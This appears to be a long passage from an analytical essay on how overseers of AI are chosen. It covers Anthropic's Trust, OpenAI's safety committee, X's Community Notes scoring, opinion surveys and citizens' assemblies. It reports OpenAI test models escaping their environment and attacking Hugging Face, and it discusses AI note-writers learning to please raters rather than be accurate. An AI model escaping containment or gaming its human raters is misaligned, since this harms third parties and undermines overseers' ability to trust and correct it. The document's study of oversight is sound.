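The Trust also gives broad reasons for its own choices. When it made Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, a director in May 2025, Shah cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Readers can confirm that Hastings ran Netflix and gave $50 million to a college for research on AI, but neither fact shows how he would vote on delaying a dangerous but profitable model.

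### The seventh director

In October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Under it, the Trust can elect a majority of the board but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose.

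The majority is less solid than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated rewrite of a news report, describes the seven seats as follows:

- the Trust elects three directors on its own;
- other shareholders, including the founders, elect three;
- the Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

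Suppose the Trust's three directors want to replace the chief executive and the three elected by shareholders don't. The seventh director decides. If she sides with the chief executive, the Trust can't replace the seventh director unless the committee agrees. The founders can't fill that seat on their own either, because the Trust makes the nomination. So the two sides have to agree on the person who would settle a conflict between them, which probably favours someone neither expects to be difficult.

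Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over its board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The exemption therefore lets a founder help decide whom the Trust can appoint.

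### Who can change the Trust

Under the rules Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees could change the Trust with the agreement of the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its majority, of the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. The required share rises over time, as the company gains experience and its technology becomes more powerful.

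Anthropic calls the stockholders' power a failsafe in case the Trust, which is an experiment, goes wrong. Critics see it as a way to escape the Trust's oversight. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The prospectus has since made more of the structure public, and thezvi reads it as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

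The trustees also depend on Anthropic for information. They can ask for whatever they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some things, such as confidential customer information. If the trustees neglect their duties, the company can sue to enforce the Trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the general public, whose interests the Trust is supposed to protect.

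### A trustee who joined the company

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee in January 2026 and left the Trust later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic cited his career in public institutions and said the Trust would choose a successor in the usual way.

Cuéllar's move exposes a gap in the rules on independence, though nothing suggests that he went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee. Trustees hold no shares, so a rise in the company's value doesn't make them richer. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job there still has a financial interest, and outsiders have no way to see it.

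Cuéllar presumably discussed the post with Anthropic before he resigned. California's new law forbids an AI auditor to negotiate for a job with a client during an audit, and trustees are in a similar position to that auditor for their whole term. Anthropic could require trustees to wait a year after leaving the Trust before joining the company. That might deter a few good candidates, but fewer than it would among auditors, since most people eminent enough for the Trust have other places to work.

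The Trust doesn't appear to have publicly removed a director against the company's wishes. This could mean that the directors have done well or that the trustees are reluctant to act, and outsiders can't tell which.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. It can halt the release of a model. It is a committee of the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, and two state attorneys general set conditions for it when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

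- The committee may require safety measures, or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the stockholders' profits.
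- The nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

The attorneys general don't choose the members. The memorandum names Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, but doesn't require him or his successors to know about AI safety. Its criteria are about independence, and an outsider can check the main one by comparing two lists of directors.

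*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports the objection that the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove the company's directors means little if the same people sit on both boards. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The agreements therefore require the nonprofit to have a second such director within a year, as Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also reports. By September 2026, OpenAI had added two people to both boards but hadn't named the second nonprofit-only director, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring.

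Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said the company hadn't pushed back. Asking for a delay is a harder test of independence than making a critical statement, because a delay can cost the company money. The public doesn't know which models he meant or what was wrong with them.

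It is also unclear how much the committee knows. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no public evidence that the part-time directors have their own staff to help them oversee the company. Without such help, even a well-chosen chair would lack what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Halting releases wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened before the models were released.

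### Which choices the companies made

The questions from Schuett and colleagues show how differently the four bodies turned out.

| | Google's council | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Advice on AI projects | Appeals about posts, advice on policy | Electing directors, advising on AI's risks | Safety and security of models |
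| Legal structure | Advisory council set up by Google | Separate body with its own trust | Delaware trust with special stock | Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Who picks members | Google | At first Meta and the co-chairs; members now help | Serving trustees, after consulting the company | The nonprofit's board |
| Binding decisions? | No | On individual posts | On the directors it elects | On releases |
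| Resources | Four meetings a year planned | Money from Meta, promised through 2028 | A right to information, with exceptions | Part-time directors, no known staff |

Companies could combine these features differently. Anthropic could let its trustees block a release, as OpenAI's committee can. OpenAI could pay for the committee's staff through an irrevocable trust, as Meta pays for the Board. But none of them has let an institution independent of both the company and the existing members choose members (third row). A university or a court could fill some of the seats, if it were willing.

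### Should overseers choose their own successors?

Anthropic justifies the Trust by arguing that company directors have good reasons to put profits first. Under ordinary company law, stockholders elect directors and can remove and sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. An AI company may also harm people who never bought anything from it and have no say in how it behaves. Anthropic concludes that people without a financial interest in the company should choose some of its directors.

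The same argument supports letting trustees elect their own successors. Investors would probably prefer trustees who don't get in the way of profits, while a board that elects its own members can take a longer view. Morley and colleagues point out that the directors of many hospitals and other nonprofits are chosen the same way. The prospectus defends the founders' voting power on similar grounds, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

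The argument against this arrangement is that a group insulated from investors is also insulated from everyone else who might notice its mistakes. Suppose three of five trustees have great faith in the company's managers and two are sceptical. If the majority fills each vacancy with someone who agrees with it, the Trust will become and stay unanimous once the two sceptics have left. One-year terms could speed this up. Morley and colleagues present them as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other frequently, but a majority could also use them to remove a sceptical colleague.

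The Trust's record doesn't fit the simplest version of this worry, because four of the five trustees chosen by Anthropic's board have left and their successors come from different professions. But people from different professions can have the same faith in the company's managers, and Anthropic must still be consulted about each new trustee.

Removing a bad group of trustees is the harder problem, because outside the Trust, stockholders have the clearest power to do it, and the Trust is meant to resist their pressure. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that favors Anthropic's governance model over OpenAI's but raises the same concern, since a supermajority of investors can end the arrangement.

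OpenAI's agreement with California offers a partial solution. The Attorney General can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the published conditions, though he can't pick or dismiss the committee's members. Anthropic could accept similar conditions for the Trust, such as a deadline for filling vacancies and a waiting period before a trustee joins the company. An attorney general is an elected politician and may have motives of his own, but he could do less damage by enforcing a few published rules than by choosing the trustees himself.

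## Volunteers who rate AI-written notes on X

Ordinary users of X, formerly Twitter, can volunteer to check facts, and X uses a published formula to decide whether their judgement counts. The programme, Community Notes, began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

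In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the programme's creators recalls that many people didn't want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading. Since September 2025, AI systems may write notes too, but only humans may rate them. The raters are first-degree overseers in Laux's sense, because their ratings determine whether an AI-written note appears. They are unpaid, unlike the raters who help train chatbots.

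### How a volunteer earns influence

To join, people need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and no record of breaking the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). These conditions mainly make it harder to sign up with many fake accounts, and none of them concerns knowledge or judgement.

New contributors can rate notes but can't write them. When Twitter introduced this rule in 2022, it said everyone starts with a "Rating Impact" of zero and may write notes once it reaches five. Social Media Today reported that the score rises when a contributor rates a note before the outcome is known and helps to identify it as Helpful or Not Helpful. A contributor whose notes repeatedly end up as Not Helpful loses points and may temporarily lose the right to write.

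A second score determines whether a contributor's ratings count in full. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in a version from 2024, defines it as

(*s* − 10*h*) ÷ *t*.

Here *t* is the number of valid ratings she has made, *s* is how many matched the note's final status, and *h* is how often she rated as Helpful a note that other raters overwhelmingly considered harassment or abuse. A rating is valid only if she made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its status, so she can't improve her score by copying a known result. X scores every note twice, and the second round includes only people who have made at least ten ratings and score at least 0.66.

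For example, a rater who matched the outcome in 21 of 30 valid ratings scores 0.70, and her ratings count. If she then approves one abusive note, her score drops to about 0.37. She would need 26 matching ratings in a row to get back above 0.66.

Contributors who also write notes must have about five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one, or their ratings don't count in the second round either. In June 2026, human-written notes ended up as Helpful only about 1.2 times as often as Not Helpful. If the rule hasn't changed, many writers probably fail it, although a few writers may have written most of the Not Helpful ones.

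Selecting these overseers by track record is practical because they make many small judgements and learn the results within days. A trustee who helps elect one director a year would take decades to accumulate 30 results.

The score is partly circular, though, because X tests contributors by whether they agree with other contributors, whereas OpenAI tested its raters by whether they agreed with its researchers. Someone who correctly rejects a false note that everybody else likes loses points. Ratings of notes that never reach a verdict, including many of the most divisive ones, don't count toward the score. A strong partisan can therefore keep a good score by rating notes on uncontroversial topics sensibly, such as those about fake shark photographs, because her ratings of notes about elections may never affect it.

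### The formula that scores the notes

Raters can call a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The model at the core of the algorithm predicts each rating as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *r* is the predicted rating that rater *u* gives note *n*.
- *μ* is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
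- *i*ᵤ, the rater intercept, is how much more generous this rater is than others.
- *i*ₙ, the note intercept, is how helpful the note is once the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint.
- *f*ᵤ, the rater factor, is the rater's position on an axis of disagreement.
- *f*ₙ, the note factor, is the note's position on the same axis.

X estimates the rater factors from how contributors have rated notes, without asking about their politics. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones. The product of the rater's factor and the note's factor is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

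According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X labels a note Helpful and shows it if the note intercept is at least 0.40. X labels it Not Helpful if the intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings, and X doesn't show them to the general public.

X fits the model by finding values that predict the actual ratings well without being unnecessarily large. The penalty for large values is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, but only 0.03 times the square of each factor. If viewpoints can explain why people liked a note, giving the note a large factor adds a smaller penalty than giving it a large intercept. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a high intercept therefore indicates that people with different viewpoints found the note helpful.

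Suppose the same 16 people rate two notes. Twelve are on the left, with a factor of −1, and four are on the right, with a factor of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the overall mean is 0.2, every rater intercept is zero and there are no penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
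| Average rating | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for people on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for people on the right. These predictions match their votes. For note B, it predicts 0.75 for everyone. The two notes would do equally well in a simple vote, but only B passes the threshold of 0.40.

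In this example the two sides have equal weight even though one is three times as large, so the left can't get a note shown just by adding more raters. But if everyone on the left liked a note, it would reach 0.40 once a fifth of the people on the right liked it too, so X could show a note that most people on the right reject.

### How AI writers qualify

AI writers also have to qualify. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating their own system.

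An AI writer first submits 50 notes that contributors don't rate. Software then checks three things:

- At least 95% of the notes must have links that work.
- A classifier for harassment and abuse must clear at least 98% of them.
- Another model estimates how well each note addresses the post without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of notes that raters have found helpful, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

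The raters, rather than these checks, judge whether a note is true, so the entrance test mainly protects raters from spam. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published a note for contributors to rate.

After that, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated Helpful minus the number rated Not Helpful, divided by the number of its notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Of human-written notes, 10.4% end up rated Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with the same record could submit about five notes a day. If eight of its last ten notes with a verdict were Not Helpful, its limit would fall to two a day.

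The quota matters because ratings are scarce. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, warned that AI writers could add to a backlog of unrated notes because they can write notes but not rate them. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before X shows it. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten.

### Accurate notes that often come too late

There is good evidence that the notes X does show are accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and others, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Official sources cover most claims about vaccines, which makes notes on them easier to get right. The figure may be lower for notes on an hour-old rumour about a polling station.

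Notes also reduce the spread of misleading posts. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note with an estimate of how they would have spread without one, and found 46% fewer reposts after the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

These reductions apply only after the note appears. A study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, concluded that notes often appear too late to affect a post's early, most viral stage, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by about 9%. AI could write notes faster, but X doesn't offer AI writers a post until users have signalled that it may be misleading.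 In June 2026, the typical post was about three hours old when it entered the largest list available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest.

Most notes never appear. Even among human-written notes with enough ratings or a verdict, about 80% were neither Helpful nor Not Helpful. Some of them presumably didn't deserve to appear, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of helpful notes. The high threshold probably makes published notes more accurate but also leaves many false posts uncorrected.

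### Do raters prefer notes written by AI?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on X itself. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their AI writer published notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with human-written notes on the same posts and had 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. Both researchers are at MIT, though they have also written a paper with members of X's Community Notes team.

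| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Rated Helpful and shown | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rated Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |

X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, but the comparison is unfair to the AI notes because they had less time to collect ratings. On posts with both kinds, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note. A note with few ratings gets a lower score even if they are all favourable, because the penalty on the intercept stays the same while there is less evidence to outweigh it.

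Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The model implies that people far to the right preferred the human notes. This matters for an AI writer whose notes need approval from raters on both the left and the right.

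A second comparison used only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes had an average intercept of 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the human notes, but the number that would have been shown did not differ significantly. So the raters judged the AI notes to be at least as good as the human notes, and perhaps slightly better.

Raters praised AI notes for good sources more often than human notes, and called them biased less often. But when raters criticised a note, they said it wasn't needed in 37% of cases for AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI writer often took jokes, satire or personal opinions literally and corrected them.

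By June 2026, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September 2026, a year after AI writers joined, the number of notes shown per day across all writers had grown by 86%.

No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts where a note was shown. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. But perhaps nobody else noticed the post, or people have stopped writing because the AI usually proposes a note first. No AI had proposed a note on another 30% of the posts, so the programme would lose many notes if its human writers gave up.

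### Coordinated voting

Groups can try to vote notes up or down. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked its followers to rate a note as not helpful because it contradicted the channel's claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note had been rated Helpful about three hours after the original post, but lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the followers caused the change, since a note's status can also change as other people rate it. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and another one.

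X's rules offer some protection. Followers who aren't contributors can't rate, and ratings from contributors with a bad record don't count in the second round. The model also gives similar rater factors to members of a group that always votes the same way, and treats their votes as one viewpoint.

The protection is weaker against people who pretend to be on the other side. In the example above, two accounts with an established right-leaning record could lift note A from 0.30 to about 0.47 by rating it Helpful. Three such accounts could push note B just below the threshold by voting against it. With ten times as many raters, manipulators would need roughly ten times as many accounts, so notes with few ratings are the most vulnerable. X could require more ratings on sensitive subjects, but notes on them would then appear even later.

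### Is agreement evidence of truth?

The formula measures whether people with different views find a note helpful, so it would approve a false note about a historical event if both sides had learned the same myth at school. It may also reject a true note. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an essay by a researcher who runs an AI note writer for election rumours, reports that accuracy and neutral wording do not guarantee approval.

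Still, agreement across a divide is better evidence than a majority, because people who would rather reject a note presumably need a good reason to approve it. Suppose a note that embarrasses the right is approved by 80% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters if it is true, and by 60% and 10% if it is false. One approval from the left raises the odds that the note is true by a third, while one from the right quadruples them.

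This works only if the model captures the divide that matters. X's core model has a single axis, while *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits a model with two. The order of topics along the second axis stayed the same in all 400 random resamples of the notes, so the axis probably reflects a real disagreement. A note could appeal to both left and right but divide people in some other way that the core model doesn't measure. In practice, adding the second axis may not change many verdicts, because the note intercepts from the two-axis model still almost perfectly separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected.

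Agreement may be more useful for winning trust than for establishing truth. If contributors on the right have approved a correction of a right-wing politician, his supporters have less reason to dismiss it as propaganda. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which Li and Bakker wrote with X's staff, argues that the system's legitimacy comes from the judgement of diverse raters rather than from whoever wrote the note. But the raters are volunteers, not a representative panel, so someone who distrusts all of them has little reason to accept their verdict.

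### Fluent notes that may be wrong

AI writers may learn to please raters without being right. X trained its Community Writer on what people had previously found helpful. The system drafts several notes, selects the most promising and discards those that raters seem likely to reject. It may also delete a note after at least three ratings if the early votes look bad. Each step makes raters more likely to approve the AI's notes, but their approval is also supposed to catch its mistakes. Raters short of time might accept a confident note with a respectable link that doesn't support it.

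X labels AI notes as AI-written, which may make raters more careful. The Community Writer also compares some notes with screenshots of their sources before submitting them. In Li and Bakker's experiment, raters didn't simply accept the AI's notes. Those who criticised a note called it incorrect about as often when AI had written it (24%) as when a person had (23%).

But these figures show what raters thought, not how many errors they missed. It would be better to test the raters with planted errors, as with the overseers of medical software. Researchers could change a date or a source in half of a set of real AI notes, then ask contributors to rate the whole set in a closed trial, so that the public wouldn't see the false ones. If most raters missed the errors, X could give more weight to ratings from those who found them.

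### The owner can change the rules

X promises that its staff can't edit notes, and it publishes the algorithm and the data, which outsiders have used to check its work. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the published algorithm and found that 99.7% of the notes received the same status as on X. This selection procedure is easier to verify than any other discussed so far.

X still decides who can join, how it scores raters and where to set the threshold. It could change the code at any time, and contributors have no vote. If X published the new code, critics could see the change but not stop it.

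X also has more influence over the content of notes than it did before AI writers joined. Its own system now writes half the notes the public sees, though the programme was meant to avoid having a company decide what is misleading. The Community Writer uses versions of Grok, X's AI model. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Elon Musk, X's owner, has worked to make Grok "less woke" and that Grok has spread false information, including about Musk himself.

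Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer gets no special access, faces the same quotas as other AI writers and can't approve its own notes. Its code is also public. This is a good answer to the worry that X will force biased notes on its users. It is less convincing about omissions, because raters can't approve a correction that nobody has written. If Grok tended not to correct certain people, raters would see fewer notes about those people and might not notice. Other AI writers and human volunteers could fill the gap if enough of them stay.

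X could make its power over the rules less worrying by announcing changes in advance and letting outsiders run the new code on old ratings. Before a change took effect, these outsiders could publish which notes would appear or disappear and whether the change favoured one side.

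## Public input and panels drawn by lot

Community Notes depends on whoever volunteers, but governments and AI companies could involve a broader range of people. They could ask the public to:

- set the criteria that overseers must meet;
- say whom it trusts to oversee AI;
- approve or reject particular candidates;
- serve as overseers.

A survey can show within days whom people trust, but few respondents would know enough to judge a particular auditor. A small panel could spend a weekend studying the auditor's record, though almost nobody else would take part in the decision.

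### Whom Americans trust with AI

Surveys disagree about whether Americans would rather leave AI to the government or to the companies that build it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) report less confidence in the government than in the companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a pollster's account of its own survey, reports greater confidence in the government.

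| Survey | Sample | Question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | Confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly | 67% have little or none | 59% have little or none |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | 2,036 | Trust to govern AI | 35% | 50% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | Who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety | 49% | 15% |
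| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | Whom people trust more to judge whether models are safe | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

These answers can fit together because trust and legitimacy are different. Someone may expect the government to regulate AI badly and still think that it, rather than a company, should have the final say. Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to give the government the final say (53% and 52%), although their confidence in it differs a lot. The comparison with Anthropic is weaker evidence, because 56% of people picked neither side and the government was restricting Anthropic's models at the time.

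In Fathom's survey, 56% of respondents trusted independent experts to govern AI, the highest share for any group. Fathom sponsored California's law on independent verification organisations, so it has an interest in this result. The wording also favours the experts, since few people would say they distrust someone the question has already called independent and expert. Deciding who deserves that description is harder, and the survey result doesn't show who should decide.

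For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of RAND asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above." Of those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. The researchers interpreted "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents who chose it may distrust every option listed, and more information might not change their minds.

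*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) also found support for international bodies. The survey of 2,000 adults was done for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of technology companies. The 15% who knew least about what AI can already do put the companies first.

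Fewer people support international control when they have to give something up for it. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 49% of Americans preferred international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), while 41% wanted the United States to keep full control of its own course.

### How trust differs by country and party

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% of people across 25 countries trust their own country to regulate AI, with 89% in India and 22% in Greece. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports that, among the same people, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Pew surveyed 28,333 people outside the United States.

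Even figures for one country can differ widely. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 31% trusted the American government to regulate it responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that survey. People may think of Congress when they hear "government" but understand "your country" more broadly.

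Trust also depends on who is in power. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, this had fallen to 61% of Republicans and risen to 74% of Democrats. The overall figure rose by only five points because these shifts partly offset each other. Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern abroad, where supporters of the governing party usually trusted their country more to regulate AI. A change of government could therefore cause a regulator to lose one party's trust and gain the other's, even if its staff and methods stayed the same.

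In the largest of these surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked a slightly different question: how much confidence people had in various institutions to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Universities and healthcare institutions did best, with 78% to 88% of people reporting at least moderate confidence in them. In advanced economies, 64% had that much confidence in big technology companies and 58% in their government. In emerging economies, the figures were 84% and 65%.

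These figures concern who should build and use AI. People who trust a hospital to use AI well may still not want the hospital to check its own use. In the same study, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if a human could correct or override it, according to the full report for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. For assurance by an independent third party, the share was 74%, the lowest of the eight safeguards. In Verasight's survey, by contrast, 89% wanted to require independent reviews of the most powerful models. People seem more inclined to support outside audits as a requirement for companies than to be reassured by them.

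### Collective Constitutional AI

An institution could ask people what an overseer must be like, rather than whom they trust. For example, the draft European standard on human oversight was open to public comment, but people who comment on technical standards are hardly typical of the public.

Anthropic tried a more representative method, though for the rules of a model rather than the choice of its overseers. It trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of written principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write one:

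1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. Altogether they cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
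3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers ranked the statements by their support in both.
5. The researchers took the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, and trained a model on them.

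They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the shares. A statement with 95% support in one group and 55% in the other scores 0.52 (0.95 × 0.55), while one with 86% in both scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have made it into the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, which is only partly fair. No group's support can exceed 100%, so a statement needed at least 72.3% support in each group, well above a bare majority. But the method protects only minorities that the software recognises as a group. If 5% of the people in each group were deaf and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, it would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90.

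The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed the public's principles.

Anthropic's researchers and their partners also made many of the decisions themselves. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, including seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because changing a constitution wouldn't enable the model to do that. They would presumably have removed a demand that doctors check the chatbot's medical answers for the same reason.

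The method could be used for overseers if people were asked the right questions. California's agency will have to write criteria for independent verification organisations by 2028, and before deciding, it could let a thousand residents vote on statements such as "An auditor must never have worked for the company she audits" and publish the results. This would work better for questions of fairness and independence than for technical ones, such as which statistical test an auditor should know.

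### How a two-stage lottery works

Members of the public can also serve. In sortition, the selection of a panel by lottery, organisers normally invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who volunteer, usually with quotas for features such as age, gender and education. Such a panel is often called a citizens' assembly.

In some countries, organisers of citizens' assemblies have to choose towns before they choose people to invite. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) presents methods for deciding how many invitation letters to send to each town, and tests them on data from a German assembly on nutrition. One condition is that, among the towns contacted, a larger town should never receive fewer letters than a smaller one.

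The second stage needs quotas because some people are much more likely to volunteer than others. Suppose organisers invite 20,000 people, 40% of them graduates, and want a panel of 50 with the same proportion. If 700 graduates and 300 non-graduates volunteer, a simple draw would produce a panel of about 35 graduates and 15 non-graduates. With quotas of 20 and 30, the chances look like this:

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
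|---|---|---|
| Invited | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Volunteers | 700 | 300 |
| Places on the panel | 20 | 30 |
| A volunteer's chance of a place | 2.9% | 10% |
| An invited person's average chance | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The quotas make up for the difference in how many graduates and non-graduates volunteered, so the two groups have the same average chance of being selected when the letters go out. Among those who volunteer, a non-graduate has three and a half times a graduate's chance, and a graduate might complain about this.

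### Making the chances as equal as possible

If the only quota is for graduates, the organisers can hold one draw for graduates and another for everybody else. Real panels have several overlapping quotas, which makes it hard to find any group of volunteers that meets them all. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that an older, widely used algorithm met the quotas but gave some volunteers a much lower chance of selection than others. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but at least one of them had a chance of no more than 0.03%. The people with very low chances tended to have many features that were common among the volunteers.

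Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, chooses between whole panels instead of adding one person at a time:

1. It finds a few panels that meet every quota.
2. It calculates how likely each panel should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has the highest chance possible.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would improve the result, adds it and recalculates.
4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random using these probabilities.

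If several solutions give the same lowest chance, LEXIMIN picks the one with the best second-lowest chance, and so on.

For example, suppose twelve people volunteer for a panel of two that must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one young and one older person. A young graduate can then serve only with an older non-graduate, and an older graduate only with a young non-graduate. The twelve volunteers can form 18 pairs of the first kind and two of the second.

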